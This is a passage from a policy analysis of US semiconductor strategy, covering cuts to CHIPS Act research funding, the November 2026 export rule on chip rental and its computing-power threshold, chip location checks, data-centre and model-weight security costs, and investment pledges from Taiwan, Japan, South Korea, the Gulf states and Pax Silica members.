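The largest part of the CHIPS Act's $11 billion for research was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Natcast ran. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities and was planning three research facilities by the time the Commerce Department cancelled its $7.4 billion award in August 2025. Natcast laid off all its staff the next month. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the change of approach caused the loss of at least two years of planning time, and that $64.1 million had already been spent on leases and other closing costs.

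The Commerce Department may be right that its previous leaders set Natcast up unlawfully, but officials cancelled the award without a detailed plan for replacing it. The new charter for the centre, published in April 2026, says that the centre may develop courses and training programmes, but not whether the department will run these itself or pay others to do so. By May, officials had not begun working with the other agencies and schools that the law requires them to involve.

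In all, the department cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards, including $285 million for an institute that had planned to give community colleges better access to training in factory simulation. It has since awarded $900 million to three companies in return for shares. Zhang (2025) likens this approach to venture capital in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. The money may produce useful technology, but a company developing a new light source doesn't necessarily train anyone who will work elsewhere. A shared research centre, by contrast, gives students practice on machines their universities can't afford.

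The direct loss of training places was small. Natcast had announced only $11.5 million for seven training providers, less than 0.2% of its award. The department has also been slow to pay out the training money attached to factory grants. By April 2026, it had paid companies $13.1 billion, of which $11.2 million was for workforce activities. Companies may be training workers with their own money, but these sums are small compared with the shortage the industry predicts.

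Some training funding remained in place. SEMI's *The National Network for Microelectronics Education* (2025) announced a first federal award of $40 million for a network of colleges and employers. The network opened four regional centres in 2026, each eligible for up to $20 million over five years. The centres are meant to share courses, teachers and clean rooms, which makes more sense than equipping every college separately.

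General research budgets matter too, because professors use grants to pay doctoral students. Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation in January 2026, but universities had to choose their 2025 students before knowing the outcome. If departments admitted fewer students as a precaution, the country will have fewer new doctoral engineers around 2030.

### What export restrictions do to skills

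Restrictions could reduce skills at home by forcing affected suppliers to lay people off. This effect has the best evidence, the 6.6% fall in employment in the New York Fed study, but the study doesn't show what those workers did next. If a laid-off process engineer moved to TSMC in Phoenix, the restriction redirected a scarce worker to a new American fab, but if the engineer left the industry, the country lost years of training. Employment records that follow individual workers could show which happened.

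Engineers may also leave to work for a rival that can no longer buy the products they know how to make. In the clearest example, former ASML engineers reportedly helped a laboratory in Shenzhen build a lithography machine, though a few recruits don't show how common this is. The controls also discourage engineers from working for Chinese companies. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help these companies make advanced chips, which gave some engineers who might have stayed in China a reason to leave.

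A restriction also gives the restricted country more reason to train its own engineers. The evidence is indirect. Chinese firms affected by the 2007 American rule raised their research spending by about half, which they could hardly have done without more researchers. Showing that the chip controls had a similar effect on training would require evidence that Chinese enrolment grew faster in the restricted specialities, such as lithography, than in chip design or other engineering subjects where China could still buy what it needed.

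American visa policy may help China here too. A Chinese engineer with an American doctorate and no prospect of permanent residence can take their skills to SMIC or Huawei, which need them more because of the export controls.

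## Protecting cloud computing and data centres

The American hardware lead weakens when an engineer leaves an American company for SMIC, a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, or a thief copies a trained model or a chip design. None of these involves carrying a chip across a border.

Renting computing power is probably the largest gap in the export restrictions. ChinaTalk estimates that renting provided about a million H100-equivalents, more than a third of Chinese companies' computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting a path of least resistance for buyers who cannot import the chips.

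A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in a little over two hours. If Chinese models are up to nine months behind, stealing the best American model would close that gap at once, but only until American developers finished their next one. The thief would still need chips to serve many users, so chip controls limit the damage.

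Stolen chip designs are less useful to a rival that cannot make the chips. SMIC, for example, cannot pack transistors densely enough to simply manufacture a stolen Rubin design. Stolen manufacturing methods would probably help it more.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses chip rental by controlling which data centres can get chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A local subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking who will use the computing power.

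The rule applies worldwide and still covers the chips after the first sale. If a Brazilian operator buys accelerators for local customers and later rents a large share of them to ByteDance, the operator needs a licence for the change of use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

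Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros and does not count here.) Its rating is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or roughly 760 H200s. At $25,000 each they would cost $19 million, and they would need about one megawatt of power. Newer chips reach the limit much sooner. Nvidia's B300 rates about 60,000, so 200 of them are enough, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

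Any Chinese company renting at scale would exceed this threshold, but 758 H200s are still useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed. A cluster just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. V3 is old by now, so a company that stayed under the threshold could do respectable research but could hardly train a leading model.

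Splitting the chips among several sites helps a customer only if the sites are separate, because the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance their work as one system. Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take more than 1,300 separate sites below the threshold.

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. That exemption could be hard to police, because a chip used to recommend videos can also train a language model.

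Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Under the rule, an operator that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less so to one that already has all it wants.

The rule also leaves a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. If the rule pushes some companies to do so, it will increase investment in American data centres, but the computing power will serve America's rival.

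### Effects in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. By November 2026 it had approved 117 data centres, 55 of which were operating (Tan, 2026, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*). Investors have put nearly $100 billion into the industry since 2021. The trade minister told operators to follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

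Suppliers and lenders reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean reporting that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that they cannot fill even existing orders. Banks have paused loans, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

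The rule did not cause all of this. Three days before BIS released it, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. Lenders may have expected the rule, but they were also reacting to the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told data-centre operators not to serve them.

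In the boldest forecast, an anonymous former project manager quoted in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) said that up to half of the future capacity signed in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity hoping for Chinese demand, and expected to profit even if they had to pay a penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity was therefore speculative before the rule. A property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled.

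What happens to the unwanted chips will be good evidence on reallocation. American companies could buy them and ship them to the United States, but many lack the electricity to run them there. They could also buy the chips and leave them in Malaysia, where their exemption gives them an advantage over local operators. In that case, the United States would gain computing power without building anything at home.

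### The rule's critics

Some criticism concerns who wrote the rule. After BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS staff will have to interpret the rule, and they know the licensing system better than the Treasury does, though unusual authorship doesn't make a rule bad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the government also used a procedure that let it skip the usual consultation before a rule takes effect.

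Morrison Foerster objects more to the government's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies, which the firm calls significant but contestable. BIS had long held that renting fell outside its rules, so operators have a fair complaint if BIS now treats old rentals as violations. The firm also expects arguments over the threshold and over when data centres count as linked.

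### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over the renting of chips, including chips in the United States. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Senate then sent it to its banking committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming laws.

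Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act disagree about its scope. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly, but American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that such bills would probably hold back AI development in the United States too. The cost at home depends heavily on whether BIS copies the TPP threshold. If it does, the law would not affect most small foreign customers of American cloud companies.

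The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. As introduced, it would give exporters 180 days to add a way of verifying an advanced chip's location. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also study further protections, such as features that resist tampering, and the government could make these protections compulsory within two years.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, because the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds.

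CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia takes in $12.5 million in about 15 minutes. CSIS is still sceptical, partly because smugglers could fake a location with proxies or artificial delays. That objection seems weak when the check times a chip's replies, since both tricks can only make the chip look farther away than it is. To fake a location in Singapore, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret identity to a machine there, which good hardware should make difficult.

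Its other objections are stronger. Many data centres keep their chips off the public internet, so a missing signal does not prove that anyone moved them. Changes to the chip itself usually take two to three years, far longer than the bill's 180 days. Foreign buyers may also distrust American chips that report their location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, although Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

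Location checks cannot identify who is using the chips, which is their most important limit. If a Chinese company rents chips in Johor through a front company, those chips would pass a location check because they are where they are supposed to be.

### What protection costs

Customer checks deal with that problem. The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, much as banks must find out who really owns an account. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies will also need records of individual transactions. Front companies will try to pass these checks, as Huawei's reportedly did at TSMC.

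Checking large customers is affordable. At $2 an hour per chip, 758 H200s earn $13 million a year in rent. If a thorough investigation of the customer costs $50,000 a year, that is 0.4% of the rent. The same investigation would make no sense for a student renting one chip, which is a good argument for a threshold.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sets out five levels of security for model weights, ranked by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second ordinary professional hackers, and the third criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. A company that wants to keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service needs the fifth level, or at least the fourth. RAND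 concluded that security against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

The table gives rough assumptions for a 100-megawatt data centre with about 71,000 H200s, worth $1.8 billion. These assumptions are meant for security at around the third level.

| Investment | Main purpose | Yearly cost | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | finding front companies | $1 million | months |
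| Hardware protection | keeping weights encrypted while in use | $7 million in lost computing | about a year |
| Physical security | preventing theft and tampering | $10 million | about a year |
| Staff vetting | catching disloyal employees | $2.5 million | months |
| Independent testing | finding faults in the rest | $2 million | months |

The total is $22.5 million a year, or a little over 1% of the price of the chips. States are much harder to stop, and the main drawback of trying may be slower work, since fewer researchers could handle the weights, and only on isolated systems. One cheap measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At a thousandth of the speed in the earlier example, copying the model would take three months instead of two hours, and guards would have a much better chance of noticing. This works less well for machines that must send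 answers to millions of customers.

Independent testing is probably the most neglected item, because a company can spend heavily on the other four and still not know whether an attacker could get in. Testing also gives governments more reliable evidence than the company's word.

A four-year lead in chips leaves plenty of time for all of this, but a nine-month lead in models leaves little. A developer therefore needs the protection in place before it trains a model worth stealing.

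### Protection or a wider restriction?

| How the lead leaks | Effect of a wider restriction | Effect of better protection |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents openly | stops it, if officials enforce the rule | none, because the operator knows its customer |
| A Chinese company rents through a front | little without customer checks | customer checks can find it |
| A buyer smuggles chips onward | fewer chips reach the buyer | location checks and inspections can catch it |
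| A thief copies weights | fewer chips to run the stolen model | the main defence |

Protection can replace a restriction when the government trusts a buyer but worries about what might happen to the chips. BIS used this reasoning in 2024, when its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed it to approve a foreign data centre in advance and then let chips go there more easily. Protection cannot replace a restriction when the worry is how the buyer will use the chips. Export rules also cannot protect model weights from theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced models, but the November rule removed it. Little changed in practice, since BIS had never enforced the framework.

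Either a ban or checks can work against smuggling, and the choice depends mainly on how much of the trade is legitimate. Suppose a country buys $10 billion of chips a year and smugglers divert 10% of them. Checks that catch 80% of the smuggling would miss $200 million. A ban would stop that too, but it would also block $9 billion of legitimate trade. If smugglers divert 60%, the same checks would miss $1.2 billion and a ban would block $4 billion of legitimate trade, which makes the ban much easier to defend.

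Restrictions can also make protection more valuable. A rival that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model has more reason to steal such a model, so a government that tightens chip controls without improving security may lose some of the benefit. In the terms of the earlier model, restrictions and protection are complements here, although a government does not have to pay for both.

A restriction can take effect quickly. BIS put the November rule into force three days after releasing it, while most protections take months or years. A government could therefore restrict sales first and relax the rule as data centres become safer. But operators will invest in safety only if they benefit from it. An American-owned data centre in Johor can now receive chips without a licence however poor its security, while a well-guarded Malaysian-owned one needs a licence. If BIS gave faster approval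 to any data centre that passed an independent test, the licence requirement would give operators a reason to pay for protection.

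## Making supply and investment agreements with allies

Most of what is inside an American data centre comes from other countries. Korean companies sell more than 70% of the world's DRAM and 51% of its NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, according to US trade officials cited in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). The think tank CEPA also points to Japan's chemicals and optics and Australia's critical minerals. The Dutch company ASML relies on foreign parts too, as the mirrors in its best lithography machines come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source comes from California.

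### When allies keep selling

A restriction needs more allies to join when their companies sell products that can replace each other. Lam Research and Applied Materials compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron in etching machines. If only the United States bans exports of these machines, a Chinese fab can buy Japanese ones, and the American companies lose the sale without keeping the equipment out of China. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so the Dutch government can block their sale on its own. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites reporting that American officials persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a licence for sending EUV equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

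The Netherlands was slower to restrict ASML's older immersion machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips. BIS issued its own equipment rules in October 2022, but the Netherlands did not require licences for the better immersion machines until 1 September 2023, and ASML could still deliver some until the end of that year. ASML's revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion (14% of its total) in 2022 to about €7.3 billion (26%) in 2023.

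No American company makes these machines, so the Dutch did not take this business from the Americans. American toolmakers were also selling more to China. CSIS found that the Chinese revenue of the three largest grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling before the next round of controls. ASML also said in 2023 that it was filling older Chinese orders it had been too busy to deliver.

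The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that when one ally restricts exports later than another, the rival has time to stock up on machines that can run for decades. The New York Fed study is better evidence that sales move from one ally to another, which the Dutch case supports only weakly. It found that allied suppliers gained revenue when BIS listed their Chinese customers.

A restriction can also lead an American company to move its own production abroad. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. According to CSIS, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China equalled about 91% of the three big toolmakers' sales there in 2016, 63% in 2021 and 32% in 2024.

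Industry sources told CSIS that much of the early change was a legal way around controls that applied only to goods exported from the United States. Lower costs in Malaysia and Singapore may also have contributed. Total sales to China grew so much that the American factories may not have shrunk. But the companies put much of their growth abroad, so this is one of the clearer cases of a restriction lowering investment at home. The foreign direct product rule removes most of the incentive to build abroad, because it applies to machines that use American technology wherever they are built.

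### Three kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What the ally gives up | What the United States gains |
|---|---|---|
| Matching export controls | sales to China | a restriction with fewer gaps |
| Assured supply | some freedom to sell scarce goods elsewhere | materials and parts in a crisis |
| Chip access or lower tariffs in return for investment | capital, and perhaps factories | plants, power or data centres at home |

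Matching export controls with allies can lengthen a lead within months, but it doesn't add capacity. Agreements that assure supply protect the capacity a country has already built. Only agreements made in exchange for investment add capacity directly. They are also the easiest to exaggerate, because a government can announce an investment total long before anyone chooses a site.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the broadest attempt at a supply agreement. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signers: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Some accounts add the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. By August 2026 there were 25 signers. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

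The Pax Silica declaration contains no amounts, deadlines or penalties. The signers "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals to AI models and "intend to further strengthen economic and national security cooperation", according to the full text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. In a shortage, for example, a Japanese photoresist maker could fill a Korean order before an American one without violating the declaration.

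On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups. The funding is still small and uncertain. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department announced plans in March to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but available records do not show that it has spent any of it. The department also invited bids for an award of up to $50 million to build a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won it.

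Even the whole fund would pay for little more than 1% of a $20 billion fab. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, acknowledges complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and missing Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it the best-placed group of its kind. That may be right, because officials who already meet regularly can arrange emergency supplies faster than strangers, though the group does not yet commit its members to supply anything.

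### Taiwan

Taiwan's agreement involves much more money and a clearer exchange. American and Taiwanese representatives signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion, and Taiwan would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and give companies that build American fabs a duty-free quota under any future chip tariff.

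While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. For a fab designed to make 100,000 wafers a year, the quota is 250,000 wafers' worth of chips during construction and 150,000 afterwards. The finished fab can make another 100,000, so the company can still sell 250,000 in the United States duty-free. If the fab ran at half capacity, that total would fall to 200,000. The quota therefore rewards companies for running their fabs as well as building them.

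But the quota is worth only as much as the tariff it avoids, and the wider chip tariff did not yet exist when the two sides signed. January's narrow 25% duty exempts American data centres (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*), and the American government had not published a review due on 1 July that could end the exemption. In June Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said she wanted to settle the quotas before the tariff was finalised and hoped it would come as late as possible (Taiwanese news agency 中央社, 2026, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*).

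The legal obligation to invest is weak. The US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* states that the memorandum "contemplates" higher investment by Taiwanese companies, which did not sign it. The broader trade agreement that followed in February needed review by Taiwan's legislature before taking effect.

The two sides also disagree about the deal's terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says it called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the United States, while Cheng called that goal "impossible", according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). The same article puts the credit guarantees at 250 billion Taiwan dollars, only about US$8 billion. The Commerce Department's figure of US$250 billion is more likely to be right, but Taiwan would pay only to cover losses on defaulted loans. If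 companies borrowed the full US$250 billion and defaulted on 3% of it, and lenders recovered half of that, Taiwan would pay US$3.75 billion.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan pledged in 2025 to invest $550 billion in the United States. Under the memorandum it signed that September, the US president chooses the projects, and Washington may raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund one. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so Washington enforces it through the threat of tariffs.

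The first project on the U.S. Department of Commerce's list is a 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, costing $33 billion, or 6% of the pledge. It addresses a real shortage of power and could supply nearly eight sites of the size needed for the H200s under the export cap. But turbines for gas plants are harder to get than money, and GE Vernova is already taking reservations for 2031. Unless the developer has reserved turbines, Japanese capital cannot get the plant running early in a four-year lead.

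South Korea pledged $350 billion, of which $150 billion is for shipbuilding and would not add computing power. The other $200 billion is in cash, capped at $20 billion a year, so at most $80 billion could arrive during a four-year lead.

These agreements became less certain when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind them. Washington is replacing those tariffs under a different law, after investigating 16 trading partners for excess industrial capacity (應 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*). Taiwan expects a final decision in early 2027. The proposed rate is 15% for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to 三立新聞網's Taiwanese television report *鄭麗君：預估美國301調查明年初會定案 有信心維持15％不疊加最低稅率*, but Lee reports additional duties of up to 25% on Korean products. Whichever is right, South Korea's pledge brought little relief from tariff threats. In December 2026 the Trump administration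 was again threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they made more chips in the United States.

### Permission as a bargaining tool

Refusing an export licence keeps chips from a buyer, but a government must grant the licence to get anything in return. It can bargain this way only if the buyer badly wants the chips, has no equally good supplier, and believes officials are willing to refuse.

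The Gulf agreements of May 2025 are the main example. Egan describes a plan to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and deals between American and Saudi companies that include more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment. The White House said the UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. At two kilowatts a chip, 500,000 chips need one gigawatt, so the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would take five years to fill. To match that growth, the UAE would have to build or finance another gigawatt of data centres in the United States each year.

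By November 2025 the Commerce Department had approved much less, up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Officials had reportedly held back earlier licences until the UAE settled its American investments, which is decent evidence that they used the licences to bargain. But MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, had joined OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, four months before the chip agreement, so some of the matching investment was probably already planned.

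More generally, the conditions that buyers accept most readily may bring little new investment. Suppose a foreign buyer must invest $20 billion in American data centres to get its chips. If the data centres earn 7% a year and the buyer's next-best investment earns 8%, the condition costs the buyer only $200 million a year. It will probably agree, but it may have been close to investing anyway. If the data centres earned 3%, the condition would cost $1 billion a year. Washington would find it much harder to get the buyer to agree, but could be more confident that the condition had caused the investment.

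To add much to American capacity, Gulf money also has to pay for something scarce. The large American cloud companies can finance their own data centres, and a matching gigawatt in Texas needs chips and electricity just as the one in Abu Dhabi does. Requiring Gulf investors to fund transformer factories or power plants would add more capacity than requiring them to fund another data centre that has to wait for a grid connection.

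The draft rule that Alper and Nellis described in March 2026 would have extended this kind of bargain to the whole world. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them being linked into a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 might have faced visits from American officials. The requirement to invest or give security guarantees would have applied only to larger installations. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the rule could help against smuggling but called its requirements "overly broad". He worried that officials meant to use it as leverage over allies.

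The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days, and an official told Bloomberg Government that discussions had been preliminary. The government can still bargain over individual licences, but no general rule sets how much a large foreign buyer has to invest.

The United States can also lose investment when it withholds an export licence. Solidigm, an SK Hynix subsidiary that makes NAND flash, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York. Lee reports that it dropped them after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its existing plant in Dalian, China. The planned spending was more than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act provides for manufacturing incentives.

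This is the most direct link on record since 2022 between an export licence and an American plant, and it suggests that restriction lowers investment. But it is only one case. Solidigm may have had other reasons, and it makes storage chips, not the high-bandwidth memory that is in shortest supply for accelerators. Correspondence showing that the company had offered the New York plant in return for the Dalian licence would settle the matter. Approving the equipment would also have had a drawback, because it would have expanded or modernised a memory plant in China.

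### How to judge a pledge

Five checks will catch most exaggeration:

1. Find out who is legally obliged to invest, and what happens if they don't.
2. Compare the opening date with the expected end of the lead.
3. Look for a named project with a site and an operator.
4. Count money that companies have spent, leaving out guarantees and announcements.
5. Subtract anything they had planned before the negotiations.

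Taiwan's $250 billion pledge shows how much the last check matters. TSMC alone plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but it had announced $165 billion of that by March 2025, ten months before the memorandum, so at most $100 billion is new. In September 2026 Taiwan's economy minister expected another $20 billion from other companies, and Lutnick expected $20 billion to $30 billion. New investment would then total at most $120 billion to $130 billion, about half the pledge, and AI demand would have brought some of it anyway.

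Actual spending is lower still. At the 2025 rate of American investment in fabs and advanced packaging, investing $250 billion would take more than ten years, although Taiwan's pledge also covers energy and AI.

| Agreement | Promise | Legal force | Best evidence of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | cooperation, and a $250 million American fund | non-binding declaration | none confirmed |
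| Taiwan | $250 billion, plus guarantees | memorandum the companies did not sign | TSMC's fabs, most of them planned earlier |
| Japan | $550 billion | memorandum backed by a tariff threat | a named $33 billion power plant |
| South Korea | $350 billion | memorandum backed by a tariff threat | SK Hynix's Indiana plant, announced before the pledge |
| UAE | American data centres to match its own | depends on future chip licences | MGX's share in Stargate, which predates the deal |

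None of the five passes every check. Japan's power plant is probably the best prospect for adding something new, because it has a site, an operator and a product, electricity, that American data centres lack. Taiwan's pledge is backed by much more construction, but less of it can clearly be attributed to the agreement.

### What the agreements cost allies

An ally loses sales if it matches American export controls, and may also lose factories if it pledges to invest in the United States. For Taiwan, losing factories is also a defence concern, because many Taiwanese believe that other countries have a reason to protect the island if they need its chips. Europe has ASML but, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, lacks the coordinated chip policy that would strengthen its bargaining position.

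Repeated rule changes also make investment harder to plan. Singapore faced limits on chip imports under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped in May. A worldwide licence requirement was drafted in March 2026 and then dropped. On 15 November Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology with the United States. The next day, as Morrison Foerster records, BIS filed a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. The suspicions about Megaspeed may be a good reason for that rule, but a data centre takes two years to build, and its owner could hardly have planned around four changes in less than two years.

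Companies can respond by designing American parts out of their products. Suppose a Japanese toolmaker earns €800 million a year in profit from China, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that an American rule will stop those sales for a year. The expected loss is €160 million a year. A €500 million redesign that puts its machines beyond American jurisdiction would pay for itself in a little over three years.

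Industry sources told CSIS that some customers in China also require toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. A Japanese executive said his company would build one supply chain for each bloc. Fear of controls can lead Chinese companies to replace American suppliers even before significant controls apply to them. The Chinese memory maker YMTC began doing so in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, with more than 800 people working on the effort full time.

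Allies have much less choice of accelerators. Even so, Egan reports that some close allies are calling for computing power that does not depend on American companies. They are unlikely to get it within a four-year lead, but they may still fund European or Asian chip projects that would otherwise have had little support. Those projects could take sales from American companies long after the lead has ended.

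CSIS argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, and that China will keep trying to replace American equipment whatever Washington does. Both claims are persuasive about China, but many allies would still prefer American technology if they could rely on getting it. Washington could offer them fixed terms, such as a licence exemption that lasts for the payback period of the plant they agreed to build. Washington would no longer be free to change the rules every few months, and that commitment is probably worth more to the allies than a lower tariff.
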